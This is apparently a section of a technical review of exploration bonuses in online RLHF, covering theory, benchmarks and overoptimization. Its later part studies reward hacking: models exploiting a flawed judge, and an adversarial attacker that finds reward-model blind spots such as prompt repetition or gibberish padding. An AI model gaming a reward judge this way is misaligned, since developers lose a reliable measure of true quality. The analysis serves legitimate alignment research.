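Besides finding a good response, the learner has to tell it apart from nearly as good ones, and how easy that is depends on the opponent in each comparison. Suppose two new responses have rewards of 6 and 5, and the reference model's usual response has a reward of 0. Against that response, the new ones win 99.75% and 99.33% of the time. It takes about 4,000 comparisons in total for the difference between those win rates to reach two standard errors. Comparing the two new responses directly takes only about 15, since the better one wins 73% of the time.

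Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, attribute the exponential dependence on the reward range to this effect. They expect learning to stall if one response always comes from the reference model, as in XPO, because the current model soon wins nearly every comparison. They tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version of DPO that collects labels in batches, with a reward model as judge. After three rounds, the model trained on pairs of its own responses beat the starting model 91.2% of the time. The model trained on comparisons with the starting model's responses beat it 89.4% of the time, and the rewards of its responses had hardly changed since the second round. The gap in win rates is small, but the stall in rewards matches the theory.

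Their algorithm, SE-POPO, makes two changes. First, its bonus favors a high predicted win rate against the opponent instead of a high predicted value. The win rate can't exceed 100%, so there is little to gain from assuming enormous rewards. Second, it replaces the opponent at intervals, starting with the reference model and then using the model produced by each stage of training as the opponent for the next. If the best response beats the current opponent almost every time, a model whose win rate comes close to that must also beat the opponent well over half the time, so its reward must be higher than the opponent's by some fixed amount. Repeating this about R times brings the opponent's reward close to that of the best response, where small differences in win rate again reveal differences in reward.

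The number of labels that SE-POPO needs grows as R⁷/ε², where ε is the allowed shortfall in true reward. At R = 6, R⁷ is about 280,000, compared with 26 billion for the corresponding factor in XPO's bound, though both bounds leave out constants. The main theorem makes the strong assumption that the probability of one text winning over another is a weighted sum of known features. Chen and colleagues extend it to more general classes of preferences. The analysis also requires that β shrink faster than 1/√T and that the best response not be too rare under the reference model, though the latter condition depends only on the logarithm of the response's probability.

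Li and Yan show that poorly chosen comparisons can defeat optimism even with few possible responses. In one example, which uses VPO's sampling method, the reference model gives three responses equally often. One has a reward of 1, the others have 0, and the calibration policy gives the good one more than half the time. In the first round, both draws miss the good response with probability 4/9. When this happens, the optimistic fit gives the other two the highest rewards allowed, because their gaps to the good response are still unknown. The tuned model then almost stops giving the good response, so further pairs almost always compare the two poor ones, which doesn't reveal how either compares with the good one. If the reward model allows rewards up to 1 and β is 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that the learner stays at least 0.5 below the best value for about 11,000 rounds.

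Drawing one response from the reference model, as XPO does, would have included the good response in a third of the pairs. But Li and Yan give a second example, in which that design does badly. The reference model nearly always gives a response with a reward of 0, and rarely gives two others, with rewards R and R − 2. Both rare responses beat the usual one almost every time, so the optimistic fit assigns both the maximum reward and the model splits its answers between them. This can last for up to exp(R)/2 rounds if the two responses are rare enough, or about 200 rounds at R = 6. Li and Yan prove a loss of at least 0.01 per round with a probability of at least 1/64, but at β = 0.1 the loss during these rounds is usually much larger, about 0.93. The exponential dependence on the reward range is therefore a real weakness of comparing against a fixed, poor opponent.

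Li and Yan's remedy is to compare a response from the current model with one from the previous round's model, and to use the current model as the calibration policy. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* draws the pairs for its optimistic algorithm the same way. Li and Yan prove that the regret of their method grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no factor exponential in the reward range or in 1/β. The exponent is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1. This rate is worse than log T, but the constants are far smaller. They conjecture that removing the exponential factor always requires a slower rate. Their analysis covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the bound grows with the square of the number of responses, so it is useless for text unless further structure is assumed.

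*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases its exploration bonus on counts of past comparisons in a feature space. It represents each response by the average of a frozen model's internal activations, and each pair by the difference between its two responses' averages. The bonus for a pair is large if few earlier pairs differed in the same direction. After n comparisons in one direction, the bonus there shrinks roughly as 1/√n, like the width of the confidence intervals in bandit algorithms.

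The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the size of its confidence interval again contains a factor exponential in the reward scale. The practical algorithm replaces that size with a constant divided by the typical uncertainty of past pairs. Less familiar pairs still get larger bonuses, but the typical bonus stays about the same size throughout training instead of shrinking as labels accumulate.

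## Do exploration bonuses make models explore, and do the models improve?

An exploration bonus can help a model find a rare, excellent response only if it changes what the model writes during training. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the standard bonus fails to do this. They define the bonus as J*(r), the best penalized value that any policy could reach under the reward r, and prove that it has no effect under the usual KL penalty and favors the responses the reference model already gives under several other penalties. The KL proof is correct for this bonus, but it doesn't apply to VPO and its relatives, which use a corrected version.

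### A bonus that cancels out

The best penalized value equals β·log Z, or written out,

J*(r) = β·log E_π_ref[exp(r/β)].

DPO-style training has no separate reward model and uses β·log(π/π_ref) in place of r. With that substitution the bonus becomes

β·log E_π_ref[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = β·log Σ π(y) = β·log 1 = 0.

When the bonus is computed from DPO's log-ratios, every model gets the same bonus, so training with it is identical to plain DPO. Comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, and the log-ratios set that constant so that the value is always zero. In the three-response example at β = 1, the rewards 0, 3 and −3 for A, B and C have a value of 0.17. The log-ratios for the same tuned model are −0.17, 2.83 and −3.17. They predict the same choices, but each is 0.17 lower, so the value is exactly zero. With a separately fitted reward model, the bonus can again grow without limit,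 as described in an earlier section.

VPO's calibration step removes this freedom by requiring the rewards to average zero over a fixed set of responses. If those responses come from the reference model, the bonus is β·KL(π_ref || π). At β = 1, it is 0 for the reference model, 0.17 for the tuned model that gives B 17% of the time, and 1.61 for the one that gives B 80% of the time. The calibrated bonus therefore increases as models move away from the reference model.

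*Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM), a method from 2024, reaches the same term by another route. Its bonus is the best value of

E_π[r] − E_π_ref[r] − β·KL(π || π_ref),

which measures a model's reward relative to the reference model's. Adding a constant to every reward changes both averages equally, so the constant cancels. Apart from terms that don't depend on π, the bonus is then −β·E_π_ref[log π(y)], the same as VPO's when the calibration responses come from the reference model. Cen and colleagues note that SELM and XPO both correspond to particular choices of the calibration policy.

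Li and colleagues accept that these methods work in practice, and attribute this to adaptations that depart from the theory. They object that VPO calibrates with rejected responses, whose average reward need not be zero. But the reward is only defined up to a constant, so it can always be shifted to make that average zero. The more serious mismatch, noted earlier, is that the rejected responses change during training.

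### Penalties other than KL

A developer can replace the KL penalty with another divergence. Many of these have the form E_π_ref[f(u)], where u = π(y)/π_ref(y) and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. KL corresponds to f(u) = u·log u. After the same substitution as before, the uncalibrated bonus is

β·E_π_ref[u·f′(u) − f(u)].

For a forward KL penalty, this reduces to −β·KL(π_ref || π). The two tuned models now get bonuses of −0.17 and −1.61, while the reference model gets 0. VPO uses this term offline to make training pessimistic, so a developer who added it to encourage exploration would get the opposite effect. With the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, the bonus depends on the average of √u, which is 1 for the reference model and 0.94 and 0.53 for the two tuned models.

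Li and colleagues extend the result to a broader family of penalties that includes the chi-squared divergence, but their proof has an error. They show that the bonus is stationary when the model equals the reference model, and treat that point as the maximum. For the chi-squared divergence, f(u) = (u − 1)², and the bonus equals β·χ²(π || π_ref), which is smallest at the reference model. Even the uncalibrated bonus therefore favors moving away from the reference model.

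Calibration also works for penalties other than KL. If the rewards average zero over the reference model's responses, the reference model has a penalized value of zero, since it has no divergence from itself. The best policy can't do worse, and it does strictly better unless the reference model is already the best policy. The calibrated bonus is therefore smallest at the reference model whichever divergence the penalty uses. Li and colleagues say that earlier corrections can't extend beyond KL, which is true of the specific formulas those methods use but not of calibration in general.

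### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues propose a correction, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB). Their condition for an optimistic bonus is that, when the current model gives two responses equally often, the one that earlier models sampled less often should get the stronger upward push. Nobody can compute how often all earlier models would have given a response, so GEB uses the reference model's probability instead.

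To meet the condition, they let the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference model in a way that offsets the pull of the penalty. The resulting bonus has the same form as the expression above, but u can now be almost any positive function that falls as π(y) rises. Under the KL penalty, the bonus is simply the average of u over the reference model's responses. Li and colleagues test three choices, which give the following bonuses once constants are dropped:

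- −E_π_ref[π(y)]
- E_π_ref[1/π(y)]
- E_π_ref[arctanh(1 − π(y))]

All three get larger as the reference model's responses become less likely, and none requires extra samples.

The terms that SELM, XPO and VPO add to their losses also fit this framework, with u = 1 − log π(y) for SELM and XPO. The bonus of Chen and colleagues from the previous section, which favors a high win rate over the opponent, fits with a different choice of u. The criticism therefore applies to the uncalibrated formula but not to the losses that developers would use.

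GEB's variants behave more like the older bonuses than their formulas suggest. The slope of arctanh(1 − π) is always between 0.5 and 1 times the slope of −log π, so under KL the third variant is close to SELM's and XPO's bonus with a smaller weight.

The 1/π variant, by contrast, can initially push the model in the wrong direction. In the three-response example, the bonus is 3.00 when training starts and the model equals the reference model. Moving half a percentage point of probability from A to B lowers the bonus to 2.67, and moving the same amount from B to A raises it to 3.99. The bonus therefore initially rewards making B, the excellent response, rarer. It still satisfies the optimism condition, because that condition compares responses with equal current probability, and A and B start with very different probabilities. In practice, training estimates the bonus from samples, so a response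 that is never sampled gets no direct push either way.

All these bonuses depend on how often the reference model gives a response, not on uncertainty about that response, so they treat a rare response with 400 labels the same as one with none. They lower the probability of responses the reference model gives often, and the neural network determines where that probability goes.

Li and colleagues also apply the bonus only to the losing response in each pair, to avoid making preferred responses less likely. They argue that the bonus remains optimistic because losing responses lie in low-probability regions. But both responses in a pair come from the same model, so a response is not rare just because it lost, and lowering the probability of responses that really were rare would work against exploration. In their ablation on Mistral under KL, using only losing responses raised the win rate by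 0.1 to 1.2 points. DPO already lowers the probability of losing responses, so part of GEB's gain could come from lowering it further.

### Measuring uncertainty directly

Another approach estimates the learner's uncertainty about each reward and looks for responses where it is high. Methods include Bayesian models, ensembles of reward models and epistemic neural networks, which are trained to represent their own uncertainty. Li and colleagues consider most of these too computationally demanding for large language models. Xie and colleagues point out that an early example, by Dwaracherla and colleagues in 2024, does not update the language model. Such a method can choose informative comparisons for a reward model, but the language model doesn't learn to produce responses it rarely gave before.

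DEPO, the 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues, falls between these approaches. As the previous section described, it estimates uncertainty from how often past pairs differed in similar directions of a feature space. Its bonus is an optimistic estimate of the chance that the model's response beats an opponent's:

σ(β·(estimated log-ratio gap) + b),

where b is the uncertainty about the pair. An older copy of the model serves as the opponent, and training replaces it at fixed intervals. The extra computation is modest, because a random projection shrinks the features and a standard formula updates the uncertainty after each new pair.

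Zhang and colleagues criticize the earlier bonuses for depending on averages over the current model's responses, which are hard to estimate from a limited set of past comparisons. A few unlucky labels can then make the model drop a promising kind of response before judges have seen enough examples of it.

To avoid new sampling, however, DEPO's practical loss computes the bonus only on past pairs, which weakens the role of uncertainty. The uncertainty term b does not depend on the model being trained, so it can only change the slope of the logistic function at each pair. That slope is greatest at zero. If the rest of the expression is zero, the slope is 0.25 without uncertainty and 0.20 with b = 1, so uncertainty raises the pair's bonus but reduces its effect on training. The printed loss also raises the probability of the opponent's past responses, while the theoretical bonus would lower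 it, possibly because of a sign error.

DEPO's regret guarantee relies on a diversity condition, which requires the pairs sampled in every round to vary in every direction of the feature space, whatever happened earlier. Ordinary sampling already gives broad coverage on tasks that meet this condition, so they need less deliberate exploration. Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains over strong baselines across benchmarks.

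### Do the responses change?

Li and colleagues compare responses from the last round of training under GEB and under iterative DPO, which collects preferences in a few large batches and retrains after each one. GEB's models more often gave responses with low probability under the reference model. This shows that they moved further from the reference model, but a smaller β would also move them further, and Li and colleagues didn't compare models at equal distances from it.

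They also measured variety by the share of word sequences in the sampled responses that were distinct. The differences are very small:

| Training | Distinct words | Distinct 2-word sequences | Distinct 3-word sequences | Distinct 4-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 1.89% | 27.00% | 63.49% | 84.18% |
| GEB, −π | 1.92% | 26.94% | 63.23% | 84.20% |
| GEB, 1/π | 1.91% | 27.38% | 64.01% | 84.48% |
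| GEB, arctanh | 1.92% | 27.30% | 63.91% | 84.47% |

GEB did not make the responses noticeably less coherent. GPT-4 rated responses on a scale from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (complete nonsense). Under KL, the average was 1.24 for DPO and between 1.08 and 1.32 for GEB.

The clearest demonstration of exploration is a simulation with 1,000 possible responses, in which the best one started with very low probability. Over 5,000 rounds of 64 samples each, DPO settled on an inferior response, while all three GEB variants found the best one. With only 1,000 responses, lowering the probability of familiar ones can shift a meaningful amount to each of the others. With text, the same probability is spread over vastly more alternatives, most of them useless, so the simulation is weak evidence of how well the bonus would work there.

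Cen and colleagues also tested online VPO in simulations with 10 and 50 possible responses. With a suitable bonus strength, VPO accumulated slightly more regret than a plain maximum-likelihood fit over the first 100 rounds, but less in the long run. A bonus that causes exploration would be expected to produce this pattern, because trying uncertain responses lowers reward early on but yields labels that improve later choices.

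### Benchmark results

Three groups have compared exploration bonuses with iterative DPO on language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows results after the third round of training. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with a fixed set of baseline answers.

| Method | Model trained | Judge during training | Test | Iterative DPO | With bonus |
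|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 8-billion-parameter preference model | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.33 | 29.35 |
| XPO | same | same | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| VPO | Zephyr-7B, fine-tuned | PairRM, a small ranking model | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.19 | 22.15 |
| VPO | same | same | MT-Bench, 1 to 10 | 7.46 | 7.61 |
| GEB, three variants | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | URM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.72 | 24.90 to 28.27 |

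Xie and colleagues warn that training runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points on both chat benchmarks they used, which is more than XPO's gains of 2.0 and 2.3 points. Li and colleagues used different prompts and a different judge, and the iterative DPO baseline for the same starting model scored 1.6 points lower in their set-up than in Xie and colleagues'.

XPO's other results tend in the same direction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, iterative DPO fell from 77.8% after the first round to 72.9% after the third, while XPO went from 76.6% to 76.0%. The fine-tuned model they started from scored 73.5%. Xie and colleagues also compare XPO with an existing model trained on the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, a simple way to get more varied comparisons without a bonus. That model scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7) and GSM8K (78.6)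 but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1), and its training needed four times as many generated responses.

The experiments differ from XPO's theory by sampling both responses in each pair from the current model, as in iterative DPO. According to the theory, this can cause problems when β is small.

The evidence for VPO's bonus comes from the first round, when VPO scored 22.53 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 20.53. Cen and colleagues present 22.53 as the best score in the comparison. VPO's score then stayed level while DPO's caught up. The bonus may have helped VPO find good responses sooner, but different random seeds alone can produce a two-point difference. The comparison may also favor VPO slightly, because Cen and colleagues took the DPO figures from SELM's experiments instead of running DPO again, and they tried two ways of ranking new responses for VPO and reported the better one.

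Cen and colleagues also trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger PaLM 2 model as judge. VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's, and a weaker bonus reduced the fluctuations. After 5,000 steps, VPO did better than online DPO in direct comparisons, more clearly with the stronger bonus. The larger model judged both the training pairs and the test, so the result mostly shows that VPO learned that judge's preferences better.

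Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison between bonuses by rerunning SELM, XPO, VPO and GEB with the same three-round training procedure. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting model on held-out prompts under the KL penalty.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| SELM | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| XPO | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| VPO | 71.6% | 78.6% |
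| GEB, three variants | 74.3% to 75.0% | 79.7% to 81.0% |

SELM beat DPO on Llama and lost to it on Mistral, while XPO and VPO did the reverse. The win rates of these three older bonuses were all within 1.5 points of DPO's on both models. Across repeated runs, DPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 0.9 points on Llama and 1.3 on Mistral, so this rerun gives no good evidence that any of the three improves on DPO.

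Li and colleagues also ran the uncalibrated bonus that they criticize on theoretical grounds. Under KL it matched DPO exactly because the two losses are identical. Under the Hellinger penalty it did worse than DPO on both models, by 1.2 and 2.9 points. Under forward KL it was 3.6 points worse than DPO on Mistral and 0.6 points better on Llama.

GEB's advantage over DPO in the table partly reflects selection, since the table reports the best of several bonus weights. If five weights had no real effect and the noise had a standard deviation of one point, the best of them would still look about 1.2 points better on average. Five repeated runs provide stronger evidence. On Llama, GEB's average win rate was 73.9% to 74.6%, against 72.9% for DPO. On Mistral, it was 79.6% to 80.6%, against 77.5%. Across two models, three penalties and three variants, 13 of the 18 comparisons had p-values below 0.05,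 without correction for multiple testing. The repeated runs did not include SELM, XPO or VPO, so it remains unclear whether GEB beats them.

The win rates appear to come from the same reward model that labeled the training pairs, so they measure how well the outputs score with that model. On AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judged, the three variants ranged from 0.8 points below DPO to 2.6 points above it. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, they scored 68.4% to 71.0%, compared with 67.6% for DPO.

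### Where correct answers are rare

The largest gain comes from a test that Li and colleagues designed to make exploration matter. They started with about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed the roughly 5,000 that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved within two tries. They trained on the remaining 12,000 and used a program instead of a reward model to check answers. The table shows the share of test problems that each trained model solved at least once in 16 tries.

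| Training | MATH, 500 problems | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8% | 57.8% | 23.2% | 56.9% |
| GEB, −π | 92.8% | 64.6% | 28.2% | 61.9% |
| GEB, 1/π | 93.0% | 65.8% | 29.5% | 62.8% |
| GEB, arctanh | 92.8% | 64.6% | 29.4% | 62.3% |

The theory in the previous section suggests why a bonus would help more here than in chat. The most useful training pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer. If each try succeeds with probability p, the probability of such a pair is 2p(1 − p). When p is 2%, only 3.9% of pairs are useful, and doubling p to 4% raises this to 7.7%. When p is 50%, half the pairs are already useful, and raising p further slightly lowers that share. In ordinary chat, the model often gives good answers, so moving it away from its usual answers does little to improve the data. The program's labels are also reliable, so once a correct answer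 appears, training can reinforce it with little risk of rewarding a flaw.

However, the filter could also keep problems whose correct answers were not very rare. If the reference model solves a problem a third of the time, it has a 44% chance of failing both tries, which keeps the problem in the set. Every training pair also contained one correct and one wrong response, so a correct answer to each problem was already available. The test therefore covers learning from uncommon answers more than discovering answers that sampling would almost never produce.

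Counting a problem as solved if any of 16 tries succeeds also favors varied answers. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest would score 50%, while a far less reliable model that solves each problem on only 5% of tries would score 56%. Some of GEB's gain could therefore come from more varied attempts instead of greater skill, although variety is useful when a checker can pick out the correct attempt.

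The bonus weights are another reason to doubt that the bonuses caused the gains. The arctanh variant used a weight of 0.000005, and the slope of its bonus with respect to log π is never more than 1. At a typical β of 0.1, DPO's gradient with respect to a losing response's log π starts at about 0.05 in size, so under the published formula the bonus adds at most one ten-thousandth of that. Yet this variant gained as much as the others, whose weights were 50 and 0.05. Li and colleagues also found stable results in their chat experiments when the bonus was anywhere from a hundredth to a millionth the size of the main loss. Unless their code scales the bonus differently from the formula, it is hard to see how such a small term could raise the average by five points. They report only one result per method on this test, so variation between training runs could explain part of the gain.

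## Do exploration bonuses make reward hacking more likely?

The bonus in the previous section helped most when a program checked mathematics answers, which made it hard for an incorrect response to score well. Training for chat usually relies on a reward model or another AI as the judge, and such judges consistently rate some kinds of poor response highly. An exploration bonus makes the model try more unfamiliar responses, so its effect on reward hacking depends largely on how accurately the judge rates them.

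### A correct judge and a flawed one

With a correct judge, a learner corrects its optimistic mistakes, because even a wrong guess yields useful information, as Xie and colleagues point out. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, an optimistic learner with no labels for B or C produces each 45% of the time if rewards can't exceed 3. C then loses about 95% of its comparisons with A, and the learner almost stops producing C.

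A flawed judge can produce a label that confirms a wrong guess. Suppose the judge scores C at 3 instead of −3 but scores A and B correctly.

| Model at β = 0.5 | A | B | C | Average reward, according to the judge | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned with the correct judge | 19.5% | 80.5% | 0.0005% | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Tuned with the flawed judge | 10.8% | 44.6% | 44.6% | 2.68 | 0 |

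The judge's average is higher in the second row, so a developer who looked only at that number would think the flawed judge had produced the better model. The true average is 0, the same as the reference model's, because B and C cancel out. If the judge overrated C by one more point, C would make up 86% of responses and the true average would fall to −2.2.

In an earlier section, C got the same learned reward of 3 from a single lucky win, an error that more labels would have corrected. Here, more labels reinforce the error. After 400 comparisons with A, C would have about 381 wins, the same record as B, and an equally narrow confidence interval. Pessimism based on the number of labels would then treat C as no riskier than B.

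### What the regret theorems leave out

As an earlier section noted, a biased judge would lead XPO toward whatever that judge prefers. A short calculation bounds the resulting loss in true quality. Let e(y) be the judge's reward for a response minus its true reward, and suppose training has come within ε of the best penalized value under the judge's reward. Since E_π[e] is the amount by which the judge overrates a policy π, the true shortfall satisfies

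J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε + E_π[e] − E_π*[e],

where J uses the true reward and π* is the best policy under it. Collecting more labels shrinks ε but not the other two terms. In the example, e is 6 for C and 0 for A and B. Even with ε = 0, the bound is 2.68, and the actual shortfall is 2.38.

The same reasoning applies to greedy sampling, which converges to the judge's preferred policy without any bonus. So a bonus that fades as labels accumulate affects only how quickly training reaches that policy. A 2026 statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the book of the same name cited earlier), describes reward hacking as decision-making under a misspecified model. It lists determining when optimizing a proxy reward remains safe as one of the field's most important open problems.

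Speed matters because, in practice, training stops long before any theoretical limit. The XPO experiment used three rounds of about 20,000 prompts with two responses each, or about 120,000 responses. Suppose one in a million responses hits a blind spot in the judge. If that rate stayed constant, random sampling would have an 11% chance of producing at least one such response during training. If a bonus made these responses ten times as common, the chance would be 70%. Once the judge has rated one of them highly, ordinary preference training can reinforce it without the bonus.

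An exploration bonus would make both reward hacks and rare, excellent responses easier to find, in the same way. Passive exploration therefore gives some accidental protection against hacks, because it tends to miss them for the same reason that it misses excellent responses.

### How much of a high score is real

A bonus also changes the kind of responses the judge has to rate. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that a response scoring s points above average then has an expected true quality of only

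s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

above average. If the error variance is a quarter of the quality variance, 80% of a high score is real. If the error variance is four times the quality variance, only 20% is. Reward models often fail on responses unlike those they were trained on, according to Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, so a bonus that favors unfamiliar responses probably moves training toward the second case.

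Optimization never lowers quality in this model, so errors of this kind can't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. That fall may occur because the judge's errors are concentrated on a few unusual responses, as with C.

A judge like this can look reliable in ordinary tests. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses that a model produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score, and the rare response's spurious score is high enough to give it the highest reward. The reward still ranks the two common responses correctly. Only about 4% of pairs sampled from the model would include the rare response, so a test on sampled pairs would show few errors. Optimization then moves probability to the rare response, and a bonus for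 rare responses would increase that shift.

### Overoptimization without a bonus

Models can also overoptimize without an exploration bonus. The main experiments of Gao and colleagues describe none, and all but one set of them also left out the KL penalty. Their stand-in for human judges had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had 3 million to 3 billion. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a formula of the form

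true score gained = d·(a − b·log d)

fitted their reinforcement learning runs well, with constants a and b that depend on the reward model. According to this formula, the gain peaks at one divergence and disappears completely at about 7.4 times that divergence (e², since d grows by a factor of e). A developer who trains well past the peak can therefore lose everything that training gained.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. With or without the penalty, the true score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. If the same were true of exploration bonuses, a bonus that moved the model further for the same amount of training would make the true score peak and then fall sooner. But they warn against using divergence to compare different optimization methods, because a model can change in ways that affect neither the judge's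 score nor true quality. A bonus may produce many such changes.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern for methods that skip the reward model. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training was offline, so it involved no exploration bonus. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. When the penalty was weak, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization when trained with IPO.

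They also compared win rates with the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref || π), which they estimated from the average log-ratio on preferred answers. Some increase in this divergence was necessary for improvement, but quality again fell when it grew too large. A bonus calibrated to the reference model is β·KL(π_ref || π), so it directly rewards an increase in forward KL. But in these experiments, the divergence changed because β and the length of training varied. Increasing it with a bonus could have different effects, especially online, where new labels arrive as the model changes.

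Later work has mostly confirmed the general pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that aggressive optimization against an imperfect reward inevitably harms true quality at high KL budgets, both for reinforcement learning and for direct methods such as DPO. It also warns about search after training, such as generating several responses and returning the one with the highest reward. Searching harder against a flawed judge is risky with or without an exploration bonus. In the A, B and C example, choosing the flawed judge's favorite out of eight responses from the untuned reference model would return C 7.5% of the time, up from 1% with a single response. With 100 responses, it would return C 43% of the time.

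### What the bonus experiments show

A direct test would require training several models that differ only in bonus strength, labeling with a flawed judge, and tracking true quality throughout training with a separate, more reliable judge. A limited search found no such experiment. The claim that bonuses make models exploit a flawed judge sooner is therefore an inference from the arithmetic above and the overoptimization results.

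The closest evidence comes from comparing models trained with and without a bonus, and it doesn't show obvious extra hacking. For GEB under the KL penalty, Li and colleagues report win rates, which appear to come from the training judge, and AlpacaEval 2 scores from GPT-4. The two measures rank the three variants differently. The arctanh variant had the highest win rate on held-out prompts (75.0%) but the lowest AlpacaEval score (24.9), while the −π variant had the lowest win rate (74.3%) and the highest AlpacaEval score (28.3). Hacking could produce such a reversal, but the win rates differ by less than one point, which is within the noise between runs. The −π variant also had the highest average reward, in agreement with the GPT-4 scores.

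The wider results are more reassuring. Li and colleagues tested three variants under each of three penalties, and all nine models had higher win rates than DPO on the held-out prompts. Eight also scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges. If the bonuses had mainly helped the models exploit the training judge, GPT-4's scores should have fallen more often. However, GPT-4 may share some of the training judge's blind spots, and three rounds of training may be too few for quality to start falling. Li and colleagues also found that too strong a bonus interfered with the main objective and worsened performance, which can happen without reward hacking.

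Xie and colleagues tested their third-round models without relying on an AI judge, using five benchmarks with fixed correct answers.

| Benchmark | Iterative DPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|
| AGIEval, exam questions | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| ANLI, logical inference | 47.7 | 48.1 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 28.7 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 72.9 | 76.0 |

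The model trained with a bonus scored higher on all five tests, though four of the gaps are under one point and could be noise. These tests would detect serious damage to knowledge or reasoning from a bonus, but not flattery, padding or confident errors in open-ended answers, which a chat judge is likely to overrate.

### Searching for a judge's errors on purpose

Bukharin and colleagues show how much easier it is to find blind spots when a search targets them. They train a language model as an attacker, whose goal is to find responses that a chosen reward model rates highly and a second reward model rates poorly. Its reward is

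R₁(y) − λ·R₂(y),

where R₁ is the target model's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is greater than 1. A response qualifies only if the target scores it above the average response of the fine-tuned model that the attack starts from. Otherwise, the attacker receives a large penalty. The formula includes no KL penalty, so nothing in it keeps the attacker close to its starting point.

One study attacked three leading reward models and had four people compare the attacker's responses with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacker's response but the judge preferred the ordinary one. The study also tested overtraining, which means training a model against the reward model for three times the length that gave the best results.

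| Reward model attacked | Overtraining, judged by people | Attacker, judged by people | Attacker, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker, judged by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each model had different blind spots. The Skywork model could give high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron sometimes rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 sometimes rewarded responses without punctuation. Even large reward models therefore have errors that seldom appear in ordinary training but that a deliberate search can find quickly.

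The attacker is not an exploration bonus, but a simpler version of it resembles one based on uncertainty. In this version, Bukharin and colleagues gave the two reward models equal weight, and the attacker looked for highly rated responses on which the models disagreed. They tested the attacks with a large reward model standing in for people, using a strict criterion that counted an attack as successful only if the true score was far below normal. This version succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 3% for overtraining and 93% for the full attacker.

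The same test shows why optimism may become riskier further from the reference model. Among ordinary responses, the disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.05). Among the attacker's responses, the correlation was −0.70, so greater disagreement usually meant lower quality. The attacker had selected its responses partly for low scores from the second model, so this figure overstates the correlation for a method that only seeks unfamiliar responses. Still, it suggests that high uncertainty about unusual text often indicates low quality, yet optimistic methods favor responses with high uncertainty.

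### Can exploration repair the judge?

The best argument for exploration is that people have to find a blind spot in the judge before they can fix it. If a bonus makes the model produce C during training, they can relabel it and retrain the judge. Without the bonus, the model might first produce C after release, when the problem is harder to correct.

Relabeling can work even if people check only some of the comparisons. Suppose C is always compared with A, there are many comparisons, and people check a random share of them and always label those by true quality. The table shows the result at β = 0.5 after refitting C's reward to the mixed labels.

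| Comparisons relabeled by people | C's fitted reward | C's share of responses | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 44.6% | 0 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 35.8% | 0.48 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 7.2% | 2.02 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.2% | 2.40 |

Relabeling 10% of the comparisons removes most of the damage because the probability that the model gives a response falls exponentially as the response's reward drops. But relabeling 1% helps little, and relabeling 10% of a large online run takes a lot of human work. In practice, people also make mistakes, and some comparisons would pair C with B, which the flawed judge would call a tie.

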